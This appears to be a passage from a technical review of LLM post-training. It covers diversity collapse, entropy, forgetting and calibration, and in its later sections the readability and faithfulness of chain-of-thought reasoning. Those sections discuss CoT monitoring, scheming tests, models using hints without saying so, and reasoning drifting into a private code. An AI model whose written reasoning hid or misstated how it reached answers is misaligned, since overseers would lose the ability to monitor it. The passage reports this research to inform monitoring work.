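In the LLaMA runs, strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further and generally lowered quality too. In theory, a stronger penalty should restore some variety, because it moves the best policy closer to the more varied reference model. One possible reason for the drop in variety is that a policy can also keep its penalty low by writing only texts to which the reference model assigns high probability.

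Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety to particular stages of training in a newer model, Olmo 3. It is an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and compared the variety of meaning with that of the base model, the version produced by pretraining. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

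| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, had been trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model produced by that imitation stage and then trained on text from more sources, which restored part of the lost variety. Both versions then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On this evidence, imitating a narrow set of examples reduces variety far more than reinforcement learning does.

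The averages hide large differences between tasks. On school arithmetic, reinforcement learning alone reduced the Instruct version's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. Some of the RL-Zero versions' variety also comes from mistakes, since they solved only 50% to 61% of the arithmetic problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% remained on a programming test.

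In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct versions lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all the variety, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's in only about half of comparisons.

The stories converged more in content than in wording. For Think, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the n-gram measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of that rise may be due to better fluency. The researchers sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, and low temperatures make repetition within a text more likely. Judged by a distinct-n score alone, the stories would have seemed to become more varied.

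### Does accuracy have to be paid for in entropy?

In training on mathematics and code, researchers worry less about monotonous prose than about whether a nearly deterministic policy can keep improving. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 update steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. After 800 steps, the figures were 94% and 93%. With H for entropy, a simple formula fitted the runs closely:

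accuracy = −a × exp(H) + b

Since exp(H) is the policy's perplexity on its own output, accuracy rises linearly as that perplexity falls towards 1, and reaches a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 70, accuracy is 33.6% at an entropy of 0.6, 47.9% at 0.1, and 50% at the ceiling. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

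They describe this as the policy trading entropy for reward, though they doubt that the relation is universal. A close fit cannot prove such a trade, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, whether or not one causes the other.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and adding an entropy bonus whenever its entropy fell below the level before training. Entropy dipped early, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended above that of an ordinary run, so the gains did not require a permanent loss of entropy.

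That experiment is still consistent with a weaker claim, that very low entropy limits later gains. When all the answers in a GRPO group are alike, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a GRPO run whose test score levelled off after about 175 steps, around the time its entropy ran out, while a run with controlled entropy kept improving. Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, the better of their two methods raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 45.8 with GRPO to 52.2.

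Other results also complicate the weaker claim. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics and science questions when trained only to lower their entropy, without correct answers. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), a looser upper clipping limit prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew very large. The evidence best supports a broad range of workable entropy levels, within which entropy is a poor guide to accuracy.

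These experiments scored answers but not the quality of the prose. Higher entropy does not necessarily improve a policy's writing. When Ziegler and colleagues added an entropy bonus, their policy produced varied gibberish.

Differences in the prompts tested could partly explain why Cui and colleagues' runs lost nearly all their entropy while RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety. Cui and colleagues measured entropy on the training prompts, while the Olmo figure is an average over 15 tasks, many of them unrelated to the reward. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell more on prompts like those in training than on others.

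### Abilities outside the task

Training on one task can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax when InstructGPT's scores fell on public tests that included reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning reduces the tax substantially. The tax is separate from fluency, since a wrong translation can still be fluent English.

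The InstructGPT study compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning when teaching the same task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they gave both methods the same prompts and tried dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and following instructions.

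Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Imitation reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from imitation came with a steep drop in scores on the old benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues investigated what determined the forgetting by using a problem small enough to train to completion. A small network had to label images of digits, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were perfect. Imitation taught the network one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning let it settle on any correct set. Forgetting, measured on pictures of clothing that the network had learned earlier, depended on the KL divergence between the trained and original networks on the new task. A single quadratic curve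 in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

The best predictor was the KL divergence with the original model placed first, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The divergence in the opposite order, which the KL penalty uses, explained 93% of the variation in the digit problem, so the order mattered little there. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%.

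The divergence also explains why imitation did better in one case. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect labelling closest to the original network and trained on it, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The training data therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm. Reinforcement learning normally has the advantage because it trains on the policy's own samples, which were already fairly likely under the original model.

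Shenfeld and colleagues note that Lai and colleagues independently found the same advantage but attributed it to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld's group tested this explanation on the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct samples behaved much like GRPO, whereas a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like imitation. These results favour the explanation that the advantage comes from training on the policy's own samples, at least for that task.

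They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always pass. If no constraint prevents it, that policy keeps all passing texts in their original proportions. The plain gradient in the film-review example does not preserve these proportions, since it raises the common passing text five times as fast as the rare one. The theorem is therefore compatible with less forgetting than under imitation, but it does not rule out a loss of variety in practice.

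Kirk and colleagues' findings only partly agree with this. On instructions with several linked steps, unlike those in training, their models kept more of their quality after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. When the test material changed from Reddit posts to news articles, both kinds of model lost about the same amount. Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone had both good and bad side effects. When entropy was lower, programming scores tended to be higher (rank correlation −0.89), but scores for following instructions tended to be lower (correlation 0.62 to 0.63).

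None of these experiments measured fluency as a separate ability. The closest parallel is Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian model, which stayed fluent when it learned from its own answers but became less natural when it imitated translations. Training on text that moves a model far from what it already writes can thus cause both forgetting and a loss of fluency. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested only models much smaller than today's leading ones.

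### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The confidence can be a number in the model's output or one that researchers derive from its token probabilities. *RLHF Deciphered* notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated but may lose this property when they are trained on human feedback.

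*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics using GRPO with verifiable rewards. The model's accuracy improved, but its calibration error on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and it became more confident even when its answers were wrong.

Jin and colleagues compared the average token probabilities of right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. An entropy bonus reduced the effect, and a penalty on entropy made it worse. In these runs, calibration was therefore better when variety was higher. Wording may explain part of this link, because a policy that has settled on one way of phrasing a solution will give its tokens high probabilities whether or not the solution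 is right.

Poor calibration need not show in the prose, and a confident wrong answer can be perfectly fluent. Training can address it directly by asking the model to state a confidence c between 0 and 1 and scoring that number along with the answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward used in one such method, RLCR, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

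reward = z − (c − z)²

If the model is right 60% of the time, it earns an average of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 by always claiming certainty and 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 by stating a confidence of 0.6. At any accuracy, the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right, and greater accuracy still raises the reward.

It is less clear whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods improved calibration but reduced accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a different objective prevented the damage to calibration in two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy.

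## Readability of the reasoning that models write before an answer

Rewards usually don't score the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its answer, though they can score a stated confidence directly because it is part of the answer. The chain of thought affects a verifiable reward only as far as it helps the model reach the right answer.

The same model writes the reasoning and reads it. This resembles the translation game in which "punk" came to mean "child", because there too the reader was not a person. Each update changes both how the model writes its reasoning and how it continues from that reasoning, so the wording can change without lowering the reward.

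Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can check readable reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this oversight promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile, and they ask developers to consider how training decisions affect it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning with almost no constraint on the reasoning. The company made R1-Zero by taking a model straight from pretraining and training it with GRPO. It did this without first training the model on worked solutions, because the researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Half of the reward depended on a right answer or on code that passed its tests, and the other half on placing the reasoning and the answer between the correct markers.

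Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The wording also changed, though the reward did not depend on it. Ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. Such words are easy to follow and may even help the reader.

Other changes made the reasoning hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's pretraining on both languages. The training included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, about 25 times in total, so the penalty can't have done much to keep the model's language from changing.

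### A reward for keeping to one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 5% of the words in an English chain of thought are Chinese, it earns a language reward of 0.95 instead of 1. How much this matters under GRPO depends on the other answers to the same question. If half of a group of 16 answers are right, the right answers have an advantage of about 1, and a gap of 0.05 in the language reward changes an advantage by only about 0.1. If all 16 are right and half of them contain 5% Chinese, the language reward is the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the same gap into advantages of 1 and −1. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

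The formula counts words and ignores how they fit together. "Table table table" would earn full marks for English.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same readable examples as R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on, while the proportion of target-language words stayed stable when the reward was used. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same either way, and accuracy in programming was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer output they can read.

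Sullivan and Koller cite the lower accuracy as consistent with their theorem that limiting drift limits reward. The lower accuracy is only weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason. The loss was small and appeared in only one of two subjects. Any second reward also diverts some of the training from the first, so the model could have lost a little accuracy even if the Chinese words were useless. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people switch languages mid-conversation.

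Later evidence is also mixed. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, so they may be harmless substitutes. But they were more common where the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model switches languages because it thinks better that way.

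### Starting from readable examples

To make the reasoning more readable, DeepSeek also trained the base model to imitate thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style before starting reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these examples were R1-Zero outputs that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. The later stages were, in order, reinforcement learning with the language reward, the retraining on selected readable solutions described earlier, and a final phase of reinforcement learning.

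In that last phase DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, because higher values led to incoherent text. It also used a preference model to score how helpful the responses were, but applied it only to the part meant for the user, to interfere less with the reasoning.

DeepSeek combined these measures, so their separate contributions are mostly unknown. However, the test on the 7-billion-parameter model shows that readable examples were not enough by themselves. The model had learned from such examples but still began to mix languages once training rewarded only its answers.

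### When an answer check leads to drift

Sullivan and Koller prove that checking a model's answers does not limit how far its language can drift from human language. Suppose nearly everything people would write for a problem is in a set of ordinary derivations, but after training the model writes one of these only once in a million attempts. Its divergence from human language is then about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. As the ordinary derivations become even rarer, the divergence grows without limit, while the proportion of right answers can stay the same or rise.

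Imitation limits how far a model can drift because the reasoning is part of what the model learns to predict. Halving the probability of an example raises its loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model whose imitation loss keeps falling can drift by at most a fixed amount.

A model's wording may not drift even when nothing limits it. One hypothesis is that drift accompanies the discovery of new skills. If the base model can already solve a task, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing solutions more common, and these are in ordinary language. If the model has to find a new solution, unusual wording can spread along with it.

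Sullivan and Koller tested this on school arithmetic with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times by imitation of worked solutions. To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought off at ten evenly spaced points and gave the fragments, without the question, to three small chat models, which guessed the answer the reasoning would lead to. A chain of thought counted as more readable if the guesses matched its answer more often.

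| Base model | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Readability difference | Difference for sibling models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The last two columns compare reinforcement learning with imitation, and a negative number means that the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow. In the final column, the readers were the other runs of the same base model trained with the same method, rather than chat models.

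Llama and Gemma had to learn most of the arithmetic, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Qwen could already do much of the arithmetic, and its reasoning remained about as readable as after imitation training. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, since the untrained model went on to invent further questions. Models from the Llama and Gemma runs also had trouble following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run changed the reasoning in a different way. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same results.

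The results fit the hypothesis, but only one of the three models could already do the task, so something else about Qwen might explain the difference. The measure also cannot fully separate strange language from bad reasoning, because readers would also struggle to guess the result of a confused calculation written in perfect English. None of the small models wrote anything as unreadable as the worst published samples from leading models.

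Sullivan and Koller conclude that harder problems will require more drift. Their theorem on reward and drift supports this only in a limited sense, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. If people usually get a problem wrong and a model gets it right, the model has moved away from the human distribution even if every sentence it wrote was plain English. Sullivan and Koller count this as drift in meaning when the model makes a typical human error and then gives the right answer. But the theorem does not rule out a model writing a better argument in equally clear prose.

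### Strange words in frontier models

Some leading models have written far stranger reasoning than the models in these experiments. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage by OpenAI's GPT-5 that the evaluation organisation METR found. It contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" between stray quotation marks, then returns to plain English with "Now final code steps". An earlier OpenAI model, o3, produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

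People tend to publish the oddest excerpts, so word counts are better evidence of how common unusual wording is. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The unusual words were more frequent on graduate-level science questions than in tests of whether the model would scheme, so they were evidently not limited to safety tests.

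In a later study with Apollo Research, OpenAI tracked o3's reasoning through training. Unusual terms became more common during the reinforcement learning that taught the model to solve problems, and some took on new meanings before safety training began. "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, eventually appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens in alignment tests, often where a reader could not tell what it referred to.

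A text can contain odd words and still be readable as a whole. In March 2026, OpenAI described the reasoning of current models as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the strange wording, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Training favours short reasoning, so the model drops words it does not need | Dense, abbreviated text, mainly where long answers cost reward |
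| Wording drifts because nothing corrects it | Gradual change in a different direction in each run, with no gain in accuracy |
| The words are leftovers with no function | The same answers when someone removes the words |
| The words have a meaning that readers have not worked out | Consistent use, and worse answers when someone removes or replaces the words |

Pressure to be brief cannot explain every case of hard-to-read reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and grew much longer, and its reward did not penalise length. Pressure to be brief also cannot explain the repetition of "disclaim", since repeating a word makes a text longer.

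Such pressure also does not always produce strange text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with a penalty for long solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the average length of its reasoning fell from 71 sentences to 24. A judge model gave each chain of thought two 0-to-4 ratings, one for how completely it covered the steps to the answer and one for how easily a person could understand it. The geometric mean of the two ratings fell only from 3.79 to 3.48.

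However, models can make text unreadable to people when prompted to compress it. Sullivan and Koller cite experiments in which Zhu and colleagues prompted models this way, with little effect on what other models could extract from the text.

o3's repetitions are most plausibly leftovers from training. Samples from before its safety training contain the new vocabulary but not the long repeated strings, so the strings probably came from safety training and did little to help the model solve problems. Reinforcement learning can also preserve useless words, since GRPO reinforces filler along with the rest of a successful answer. Even with a length penalty, a few extra tokens in a chain of thousands barely reduce the reward.

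The fourth explanation requires a model to reason in something other than ordinary language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that do this, using tokens invented for the purpose. After a preparatory training stage, performance on mathematics, general instructions and questions requiring several facts improved as the invented vocabulary grew, up to a point. When the researchers skipped that stage and used reinforcement learning alone, the meaningless tokens did not become a useful language, and the models did worse than before training. Giving an existing word a new sense is a smaller step, and OpenAI reports that this happened with some of o3's terms.

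Uncorrected drift fits the gradual spread of these terms and the differences between Sullivan and Koller's runs. It is also compatible with the fourth explanation, because a word's meaning can change by accident and the model can then come to rely on the new meaning. The evidence therefore favours drift as the explanation for much of the vocabulary and leftovers as the explanation for the repetitions. Compression may also contribute where training penalises length.

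A more direct test would be to cut a chain of thought just before and just after an odd passage, then sample many continuations from each point. If the passage has no function, both sets of continuations should contain the same mix of answers. Researchers could also study the training itself, using the method in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help show whether unusual words spread because the reward favoured them or for another reason.

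### Why some models remain readable

Judging from published transcripts, most other developers' models write reasoning that is much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, so strong reasoning does not require strange vocabulary.

The readability of a model's reasoning may depend partly on the text it learns to imitate before reinforcement learning. A model that first imitates clear reasoning will mostly produce clear reasoning during reinforcement learning, so training reinforces that style. The same process can pass on a bad style if a developer trains a new model on an older model's reasoning.

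Rewarding the reasoning directly may also make it readable. DeepSeek used both methods for R1. Anthropic has reportedly said that it rewarded the reasoning of its Claude models directly until the 4.5 generation. From that generation on it no longer did so, but it still began by training the models on reasoning from earlier ones. Their clear prose could therefore come from models whose reasoning was rewarded directly. Outsiders usually know too little about a model's training to tell which method made its reasoning readable.

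Developers can apply such pressure without knowing it. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let the reward depend on the chain of thought while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor those models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing and estimated that it removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

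The appearance of a model's reasoning is a proxy for how well the text explains the way the model reached its answer. Rewarding that appearance can make the text look better without making it a better explanation.

### Training for reasoning that others can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training a model only for correct answers to school arithmetic problems made its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones and rewarded a larger model, the prover, for right solutions that the verifier accepted. They rewarded another prover for convincing wrong solutions, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from.

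As training progressed, the helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check, and human judges working under a time limit assessed them more accurately. However, the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone.

A weaker model can also be used to measure how predictable the reasoning is. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) pairs a strong "senior" model with a weaker "junior" one, and the junior predicts the senior's reasoning better than it predicts reasoning from a model trained with plain GRPO. The senior also uses fewer of the headings and set phrases of a formatted report than the plain GRPO model, and more words that connect one step to the next or introduce a check.

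Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z, each with an output o. The reward for pair i is

reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

The first term is high if the model would probably give this output after the chain of thought that produced it. The second is high if the model would probably give the same output after any of the n chains. Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token with a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average probability is 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If all four chains consist of the same stock phrases, the output is equally likely after each, and the reward is zero.

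This calculation needs no labels or judge. Averaged over many samples, it estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. Anwar and colleagues give the same reward to every reasoning chain above the 75th percentile, so training concentrates on the less informative ones.

However, the reward does not measure whether people can read the reasoning, so a private code that the model could decode perfectly would still earn a high reward. Anwar and colleagues therefore also limit how far the model's output after a given chain of thought can differ from what the original model would have written after the same chain. This discourages the model from giving old wording a new meaning. The limit does not apply to the chain of thought itself, so training can still change the reasoning.

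They tried the method on the GPT-OSS model whose reasoning they had shortened. All the training used science questions, so the other two tests, a broad set of exam questions and the AIME, show whether the effect carried over.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
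| Exam questions | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, the score recovered to about 3.66. Accuracy on the exam questions and the AIME stayed the same or improved, unlike in the prover-verifier experiment, where improving readability reduced accuracy. The drawback was longer reasoning. On the science questions with the same settings, the average length for the model whose reasoning had not been shortened rose from 71 sentences to 115.

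These are modest improvements to text that was already fairly clear, and the ratings come from a model instead of human readers. In this and two other recovery tests, Anwar and colleagues first degraded the models on purpose. They also improved some models that they had not degraded, but it is an open question whether the method can undo drift like o3's.

### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

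Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer. A model can write a clear, well-argued explanation for an answer it reached some other way. One way to test for this is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that, in tests of this kind, models often used a hint without mentioning it.

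Readable steps can also be invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers to school mathematics problems often followed faulty reasoning, and more often when the problems were harder. The researchers had put no pressure on the reasoning to look a certain way. A reward that checks only the final answer would give these solutions full credit.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought affected the answer. They cut the reasoning off after each step, sampled 50 continuations from that point, and recorded how often these reached the original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points and the change was very unlikely to be due to chance.

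Two sentences in a model's reasoning can be equally readable and look equally important but affect its answer differently. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error "in the problem setup", and the probability of its eventual answer did not change. It later wrote that the error might be "in the coordinate assignment for point A". That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

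Capable judge models identified consequential steps somewhat better than a simple baseline, but far less well than measurement noise allowed. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot with wrong answers but much less with right ones. The text of a step therefore contains only part of the information about what the step does.

If every likely alternative to a reasoning step would have worked equally well, replacing the step has no measurable effect, even though the model needed a step of that kind. This may partly explain why easier problems had fewer consequential steps.

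Anwar and colleagues applied a similar test to their own method. The share of shortened chains of thought with at least one consequential passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9% after training. The margins of error overlap considerably, so it is uncertain whether making the reasoning more informative also made it matter more to the answer.

Reasoning can also be unreadable but faithful. If o3's odd terms have meanings that the model uses, rewriting them as standard English could make the text easier to read but less accurate as a record. Du and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. This suggests that harder tasks may help keep reasoning faithful even as they encourage drift.

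OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. When a model can more easily adopt a given style of reasoning, a plain style is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.
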